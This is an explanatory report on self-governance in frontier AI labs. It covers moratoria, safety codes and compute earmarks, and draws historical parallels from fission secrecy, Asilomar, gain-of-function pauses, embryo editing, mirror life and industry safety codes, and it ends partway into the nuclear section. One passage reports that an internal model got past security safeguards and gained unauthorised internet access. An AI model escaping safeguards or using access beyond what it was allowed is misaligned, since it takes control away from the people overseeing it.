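# Self-governance and dedicated safety funding in rapid AI development

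## What it means for researchers and labs to govern themselves

Self-governance in AI development means that researchers or companies set rules for their own work and enforce them without legal compulsion. The practice is older than AI. Biologists have halted their own experiments, and nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have written safety codes for themselves. In AI the promises come mainly from frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these promises restrain the work, for example by requiring a test before release. Others direct money, staff or computing power toward safety research, which is work to understand, align, monitor or secure AI systems, as opposed to making them more capable. (To align a system is to give it the aims its developers intend.)

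In late 2026, AI companies still largely decide for themselves how fast and how far to train their next models, so a great deal depends on their promises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Yet Congress has passed no law that limits the training of frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final version. The executive branch has some control over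 the companies, but over releases and audits rather than training. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as the Trump administration's approach in practice, and a White House body has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three instruments

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of work, for a set time or until a stated condition is met. A single company can also impose one on itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models so that it could work on safety and security.

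A safety code is a set of standing rules of conduct that members of a profession or industry agree to follow. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six technology companies accepted one at the White House that same month. Under its terms, each company runs internal controls on its models, keeps a team to check that the controls work, brings in an outside auditor, and assigns oversight to a board committee.

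An earmark is money, staff or compute that a company reserves for one purpose, here safety research. In the best-known example, OpenAI promised in 2023 that 20% of the compute it had secured by then would go to research on aligning superintelligent AI.

These instruments depend on one another. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so there was little to study. He believes that has changed, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a moratorium depends mostly on the research done during it, and somebody has to set aside people and chips for that research.

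### Self-governance, regulation and the backstop

Under self-governance, a company or group of companies writes the rules and can punish those who break them, whereas under regulation a government does both. Self-regulation with a backstop falls between the two: an outside authority, usually a government, can act if self-governance fails.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a good example of the mixed kind. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law lists subjects that a framework must address, including catastrophic risk and outside evaluation, but the company writes the framework itself. For a company at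 the revenue threshold, $3 million is only 0.6% of a year's sales, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

The White House accord is a form of self-governance, though it too can look like a mixed case because President Trump signed it alongside the executives and called it "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, and it establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path toward a standard that the industry sets for itself.

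### What a lab can pause or set aside

A lab's promise to "pause" or to "set aside resources" means little until we know which part of its work the promise covers. The basic input to this work is compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips) that a lab uses to train, study and run its models. A chip doing one of these jobs is not available for the others, so a share of compute can matter as much to safety researchers as a budget in dollars.

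A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run sets these weights. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), it usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Further training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding some answers over others. New York defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting the later stages as well as the original run, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

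A lab can deploy a model internally or release it. In internal deployment, the lab's own staff and automated systems use the model, often to write code or run experiments. In a release, people outside the lab get access, either through a product such as a chatbot or through published weights that anyone can download.

This distinction matters for safety because a model can do harm before any customer sees it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Internal deployment is also where recursive self-improvement happens, as labs use AI systems to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. A lab could therefore withhold every release for a year and still use its newest model to build the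 next one. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 show how specific a promise can be. One delays the start of pre-training, and another imposes a 14-day ban on using a finished frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

### Why labs undersupply safety research

Economists call something a public good when many people can benefit from it at once and the provider cannot easily make them pay. Much safety research is a public good in this sense. A lab that publishes a better way to detect deception in its models helps every other lab that trains similar models, as well as people who will never buy its products but would have suffered from an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes this spread as part of Anthropic's founding strategy, writing that published safety innovations "could be adopted by other companies".

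The burden of safety work falls on the lab that does it. The lab pays staff who could otherwise have been making models more capable. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. The work also takes compute and time. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

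Suppose a safety project costs $10 million, is worth $4 million to each of five labs, and spares the public $30 million of expected harm. Its total value is $50 million, five times its cost. But a lab that pays for it alone loses $6 million, while each of its rivals gains $4 million without paying, so no lab funds it. If all five share the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out ahead. Self-governance can therefore fund projects that no single lab would, through a joint promise to contribute. Each lab would still prefer that the other four paid, so the promise needs some means of enforcement. If the project cost $25 million instead, it would still be worth twice its cost to society, but the five labs together would gain only $20 million from it. No agreement based on their own gains would cover the cost, so the money would have to come from a funder that also values reducing harm to the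 public.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give another reason to expect too little spending on safety. An accident could cause more harm than the developer is able to pay for in compensation, and the developer has no financial reason to consider damage beyond that limit. They also note that a company may be willing to sacrifice safety to win a race if it expects the winner to take everything.

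Labs still have a commercial reason to do some safety research, because customers want models that follow instructions. Amodei claims that competition can also raise standards. He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is an executive describing his own firm's influence, and he gives no figures. Such pressure also works only for practices that recruits or customers can see. The shortfall in safety research should be worst in slow, unglamorous work that mainly prevents accidents.

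### Five questions to ask of any promise

Promises about safety differ so much in subject that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

1. What triggers the duty?
2. What does it require?
3. Who checks?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. How can the promise be changed or dropped?

A company might pledge in a press release, "We will spend 10% on safety." Because this pledge sets no date and names no event that would trigger the spending, the company could begin next month or in three years, or claim to have begun already.

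The pledge's requirements are also unclear, because its wording doesn't specify what the 10% is a share of. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year, including $1 billion on researchers' salaries. A tenth of the whole budget is $1 billion, while a tenth of the research payroll is $100 million, and either amount would satisfy the wording. The word "safety" is just as vague. It might cover only research into whether models deceive their operators, or it might also include the content filters and account security that any commercial product needs. A company that chose the broader definition could meet its pledge by relabelling work it already does.

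Nobody outside the company can check any of this, since the accounts and the records of chip use are private. Hiring an auditor only partly solves the problem. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, pointed out that independent auditing will remain "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish what they are committing to. The pledge sets no penalty for a breach, so the company risks only embarrassment, and only if someone finds out. It can also withdraw the pledge at any time, by announcing a new policy or by ceasing to mention the old one.

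The company could easily write a tighter version. Starting January 1, it would give at least 10% of the chip-hours it uses each quarter to projects on a published list of safety topics. An outside auditor with access to the usage records would publish the figure. If the company fell short, it would start no new frontier training run until it had made up the difference, and any change to these terms would take effect six months after the company announced it. Someone would still have to judge whether a project belonged on the list, but an outsider could tell whether the company had kept its word, which was impossible with the original sentence.

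### The case for and the case against

The case for self-governance starts with speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and observes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judge the strongest of the three federal bills, would not take effect for 18 months, whereas a lab can change its own rules the same day. Labs also have expertise and information. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to what goes on inside the companies. Law may also burden the wrong firms. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders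 beg* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objected that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's proposed rules but makers of small custom models cannot. These are real advantages, but developers' expertise is a reason to let them help write the rules, not to let them decide whether they have complied. Schuett and colleagues themselves want the law to impose broad principles, with close oversight, while developers work out many of the details.

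The main objection to self-governance is conflict of interest. A lab that tests its own model is, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* puts it, both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology, and it stands to lose revenue if the assessment goes badly. The same conflict may arise when labs help draft legislation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers put the company's business interests ahead of its stated worries about safety. Self-governance also cannot bind companies that choose not to take part. The leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord, so it does not bind them. If a group of companies did find a way to bind outsiders, a handful of powerful labs in one country would be writing the rules for everyone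 else, a complaint that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian lab Cohere, has already made. Amodei, who has done more than most executives to promote voluntary measures, accepts that outsiders and defectors are a problem. He thinks a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger, and he has asked Congress to make the central ones compulsory.

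## Moratoria that scientists imposed on themselves

Amodei fears that one defector could undo a voluntary agreement, as happened among physicists in 1939. That spring, a few physicists tried to keep results that pointed toward an atomic bomb out of the journals. Colleagues in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but a laboratory in Paris refused and the plan collapsed. Biologists have since tried similar restraint, usually with more success, on gene splicing, bird flu, human embryos and, most recently, mirror-image bacteria.

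### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In a chain reaction, a neutron breaks up an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up other nuclei. By 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the version he then had in mind, and they suspected he was after money because he had patented it.

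Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in December 1938, which gave Szilard a possible way to produce a chain reaction. Whether it would work depended largely on how many neutrons each splitting nucleus released. If each fission causes on average *k* others, a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th round. Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies out. At *k* = 2, the eightieth round alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, doubted that fission released enough neutrons, and answered "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested secrecy.

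On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained the danger and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and on March 16 *Nature* published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

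The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* that same day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When news of the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Joliot would have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they could read his work without sharing their own.

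On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. A group in Washington studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold its future papers.

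Joliot replied in early April that he would publish. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected that manuscripts passing around four countries would reach Germany anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the discovery before Joliot's group, so the secret seemed to be leaking already.

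After the French refusal, the Columbia physicists could no longer keep the secret by waiting, and they stood to lose credit for their work, so they released their papers. On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

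The US government's account of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the failure to Joliot's refusal, as do Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967). This is fair, but Szilard's side made the refusal more likely. It sent its cable only after the French had published, and it never got Fermi or Bohr, who had influence in Paris, to write in support.

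The second attempt went better. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to help and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, but the committee did nothing. In April 1940, an admiral sitting in on the committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

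Some physicists had already begun withholding results. Szilard had held back his own paper on reactor design, and George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon later that year and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

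In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step toward making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a small committee at the National Research Council, was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without government involvement. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with the original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit.

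Both schemes applied to any result that might help someone start a chain reaction, and both delayed publication without stopping experiments. They differed in enforcement. In 1939 nobody could check what a laboratory sent to a journal, and a laboratory that published gained priority over those that waited. Nobody had the authority to declare the danger over, either. In 1940 Breit's committee read the papers and decided which were harmless, and an author who defied it would have struggled to find an American journal. The fall of France probably mattered as much as the design of the 1940 scheme. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

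### The Berg letter of 1974

Unlike the physicists, who had worried about what others would do with their results, biologists in the 1970s worried about the experiments themselves. These experiments used recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from separate sources, often different species. To copy it, researchers usually insert it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that multiplies inside a bacterium. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut, so a dangerous gene might conceivably spread from the laboratory to the public.

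Paul Berg of Stanford planned the first experiment to cause alarm. He and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, meant to join DNA from a monkey virus, SV40, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the combined DNA into bacteria. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), an instructor on a course that Mertz attended in 1971 telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a working method for such experiments. With John Morrow, they soon used it to copy frog genes in bacteria, which could presumably copy more dangerous genes too. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

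Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have. It also included new combinations of resistance that do not exist in nature.
- Type 2 would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

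The eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, warned against joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids lightly, because many animal cells carry sequences that also occur in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they were acting on a potential risk, not a demonstrated one.

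The letter defined the forbidden work precisely, set a condition for resuming it, and called for a meeting to judge whether scientists had met that condition. Nobody inspected laboratories, and a violator risked only the anger of colleagues. Even so, Cook-Deegan reports no known violation, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Johnson, of the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his company also halted such work. A secret experiment could have escaped notice, but a scientist would have had to publish it to get credit.

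### Asilomar and the matching of containment to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg's committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. The participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, under what precautions.

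The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. It described four levels of containment, and recommended that precautions be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

| Risk level | Experiments it covers | Main precautions |
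|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The new organism is unlikely to cause more disease or resist treatment | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that of the surroundings, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
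| High | The new organism could do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids |

Researchers who combined DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could usually work at the minimal containment level. DNA from mammals or birds required the moderate level because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from a frog generally required only the low level, with the safest bacteria available. Researchers were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

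The most useful idea at Asilomar was biological containment. Besides keeping bacteria in with filters and air locks, researchers could breed strains that die outside the laboratory and plasmids that cannot move to other bacteria. If the physical and biological barriers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose one bacterium in a million gets out of the building, and one escaped bacterium in a hundred million survives outside. The chance that any given bacterium escapes and survives is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁴. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² bacteria, so a laboratory could expect one surviving escape for every hundred litres it grew, which is why large cultures caused concern. Researchers also had a reason to develop weaker strains, which could let them work in cheaper laboratories with less physical containment.

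### The NIH guidelines and the San Francisco breach

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee immediately adopted the Asilomar draft as interim rules. Full guidelines followed on June 23, 1976. NIH (1976) announced that they would apply from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them. NIH was the main funder of the research, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes, so it could set standards without a new law. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff nonetheless warned against letting NIH regulate the field. Companies that used their own money did not have to comply, but private researchers generally did.

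The scientists' promise to one another had become a condition of funding. Each institution had a biosafety committee. The scientist in charge of a project had to report problems to that committee and to NIH, and violators could lose grants. The advisory committee debated proposed changes in public before the director decided on them.

The system was seriously tested within a year. Groups at UCSF and Harvard were racing to clone the insulin gene, and the UCSF researchers wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322. In mid-January 1977 the advisory committee approved it provisionally, but nobody could use a plasmid until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, heard by telephone that NIH had approved pBR322 and started work. On February 4 he and his colleagues learned that the director had not certified it. They kept growing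 and examining their clones until at least March 3, by which time they had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene ever cloned.

William Rutter, who headed the department, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, the deputy director of NIH. Rutter later testified that they agreed the laboratory would destroy the clones and nobody would make a formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19. He cloned the gene again in a different plasmid, which NIH certified on April 18, and in May Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach. The university's own biosafety committee learned of it only through rumours. The public found out on September 30, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. A Senate hearing followed, and NIH and the university investigated but took no further action.

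The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that the researchers claimed at the time to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. A federal judge in a patent case between the University of California and Eli Lilly later found that they had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4, had kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones, and had used data from it in their published paper. Goodman's notes of a call on March 15 to Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, include the words "Lay low. Not approved." The judge held the university's patent unenforceable because of this conduct. An appeals court reversed that holding in 1997 because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner, but it did not find that the laboratory had obeyed the rules. It agreed with the judge that the disputed claims were invalid for lack of an adequate written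 description. Cook-Deegan, who reprints the judge's findings, classes the breach as inadvertent, which is right only for the first few weeks.

The breach endangered nobody. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. Concealing the breach was more serious, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the field that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a violation might have led to a stricter law. If Rutter's account is right, scientists kept governing themselves through those months partly because a senior official at the agency in charge helped keep a violation quiet.

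NIH was harsher with Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He resigned as head of his department. NIH ended several of his grants and, for three years, required him to attach the report on his misconduct to new applications. His case differed in that he had lied to patients and colleagues, and most of the outrage was about the patients.

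By then NIH had already begun to relax the guidelines. In December 1978 it added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them not biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The revised guidelines of January 1979 reduced containment for *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain used in about 80% of all studies. A year later NIH lowered the physical containment requirements again for many experiments with this strain. These changes were supported by findings that bacteria exchange genes widely in nature and that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, which made a stray animal gene less likely to do anything inside a bacterium. The Asilomar statement had anticipated that the hazards might prove smaller than feared, and had provided for precautions to change accordingly.

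### Why the pause held, and what it left out

The usual explanation for Asilomar's success is that few laboratories could do the work, one agency paid for most of it, little money was at stake and the pause was short. The small number of laboratories and the short pause are both good explanations. Morrow's frog experiment relied on a plasmid from Cohen and an enzyme from Boyer, and few groups had such materials. The pause lasted seven months, and scientists could do other experiments in the meantime. NIH, the main funder, had no rules to enforce in 1974, so its role better explains why researchers later followed the guidelines than why they paused.

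*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that gene cloning attracted commercial interest from the start. In May 1974, a Stanford licensing manager approached Cohen after reading a *New York Times* article about bacteria that might one day make insulin. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure in June, a month before the Berg letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. The application covered completed work, so it did not violate the moratorium, and Cohen said he would not profit personally. But few participants at Asilomar knew about the application, and Berg feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

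Still, in 1974 nobody stood to lose a commercial race by waiting. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after the pause ended. The San Francisco breach came the following winter, during a contest that companies were watching closely. A visitor to Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The strictest rules applied to natural human DNA, so Boyer legally avoided them by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, which Genentech used to produce insulin in 1978. This may even have made the work safer, because an artificial gene contained no unknown animal DNA.

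Critics of Asilomar, notably the historians Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, object to what the organisers left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. The committee considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Most of the invited scientists were molecular biologists, and Johnson argues that the conference overestimated the danger because these were the wrong specialists to judge it. He says restrictions loosened once people who understood infectious disease had more influence.

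The organisers narrowed the debate, which was probably necessary for 150 people to agree on anything in less than four days. An experiment can show whether a weakened bacterium survives in the gut, but not whether parents should choose their children's genes. Unfortunately, nobody set up another meeting for the excluded subjects, and scientists kept control of the agenda.

The charge that Asilomar served to head off legislation is harder to judge. The evidence for that motive is weak in 1974, when Berg's group asked a federal agency to write rules, and much stronger by 1977. NIH director Donald Fredrickson wanted to keep review flexible and leave much of it to universities, while Cohen and other scientists fought against a statute. Congress passed none of the sixteen bills its members introduced over several years. Cook-Deegan attributes their failure to the lobbying but also to the broader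 advisory committee, the growing evidence of safety and the first successes in cloning genes. He thinks the country was lucky to avoid a rigid law, because the feared hazards never appeared. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1977, though, and without a law the guidelines never bound private companies.

### Bird flu experiments

The next well-known pause, on bird flu research, was less orderly. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a form of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. A US advisory board recommended that the two teams publish their work without the details that would let others repeat it. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced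 a 60-day pause on experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals.

The 60-day pause lasted a year. The advisory board changed its mind about the papers, and both appeared in full by June. In January 2013 forty researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their safety rules, while laboratories with US funding waited for new American guidelines. The pause covered a clear set of experiments, and no breach is known. But it had no inspectors or penalties, and the researchers who wanted to resume decided when it would end. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also finished their most feared experiments before the pause began, unlike Berg's group, which had stopped before doing theirs.

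In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government itself stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring a special review of such projects before funding them.

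A funder can stop payments at once, but this affects only researchers who take its money. From 1980, for example, the US government in effect refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), but the work continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 congressional study which concluded that, by doing so, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field.

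President Trump returned to a funding pause in May 2025, when he signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend support for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed that September without one. Under the order, violators could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years, a much heavier penalty than the flu researchers had set themselves in 2012. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money, which has been a gap in funding rules since 1976.

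### Edited embryos

Baltimore had kept human genetic engineering off the programme at Asilomar, but CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it a practical problem. Editing an embryo is more contentious than treating a patient because the child can pass the changes on. Governments had taken different approaches to such heritable changes long before CRISPR. The NIH advisory committee said it would not consider proposals "at present", Germany made them a crime, and Britain used a licensing authority. Cook-Deegan preferred the American wording because the committee could drop it after a public announcement. He pointed to a proposal to use part of a donor's egg to spare children from a disease of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes. German law would probably have made this a crime, although its drafters had something quite different in mind.

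In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore as chairman, declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Despite this declaration, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

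The consensus stated what scientists should not do, but it named nobody to monitor them or to decide when society had agreed. He Jiankui could therefore argue that he had met reasonable conditions, and he cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies that would have allowed trials under strict limits. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm. At a second summit in Hong Kong, days after the news broke, Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation by scientists. The scientists could not punish He themselves. After the children were born, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made such work a specific crime in its penal code.

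In March 2019, Berg joined other scientists in calling for a formal moratorium on heritable editing, under which each country would agree to forbid it for a fixed period. Cook-Deegan had warned two decades earlier that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals". Such an individual would have had trouble getting the materials in 1974, but by 2018 any well-equipped fertility laboratory could obtain CRISPR, and one willing scientist with a few assistants could do the editing.

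### Mirror life

The current effort concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it.

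In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in *Science* and published an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. They thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away. Some of them had a personal stake, as Berg had in 1974. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working toward a mirror cell before she gave it up.

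Under the mirror life proposal, scientists would promise not to begin the work, so the moratorium would apply before any accident or warning sign. It depends on funders turning down applications and on colleagues noticing suspicious work. There is no inspector, and a scientist who ignored it would face no specific penalty. Scientists could lift it if they found good evidence of safety, but that evidence may be harder to get than it was in the 1970s, when researchers could start with weakened bacteria carrying harmless genes and work up to riskier experiments. The most informative test of mirror life would require the organism that the moratorium is meant to prevent.

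A ban would cause little disruption today, because no laboratory has a mirror cell and no company sells anything that depends on one. Deciding whether to restrict the steps toward making one is harder. Mirror proteins could make long-lasting drugs, since the body's enzymes struggle to break them down, and a mirror ribosome (ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins) would make them much easier to produce. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to build. Scientists who agree that nobody should make a mirror cell still disagree about whether to build the ribosome.

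## Industry safety codes in nuclear power and chemicals

Unlike biologists, who could postpone their riskiest experiments, electric utilities and chemical companies have plants to run every day, so after a disaster in each industry they adopted safety codes instead of halting work. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Canadian chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American manufacturers adopted it a few years later. INPO sends inspectors into its members' plants, whereas the American version of Responsible Care let companies grade themselves until 2005. The evidence is mixed on whether a code needs inspectors and penalties to work, especially when it comes to preventing chemical accidents.

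### Why utilities agreed to police one another

About half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped, but the public reaction stopped the growth of American nuclear power for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill. Utilities that had done nothing wrong suffered along with the plant's owner.

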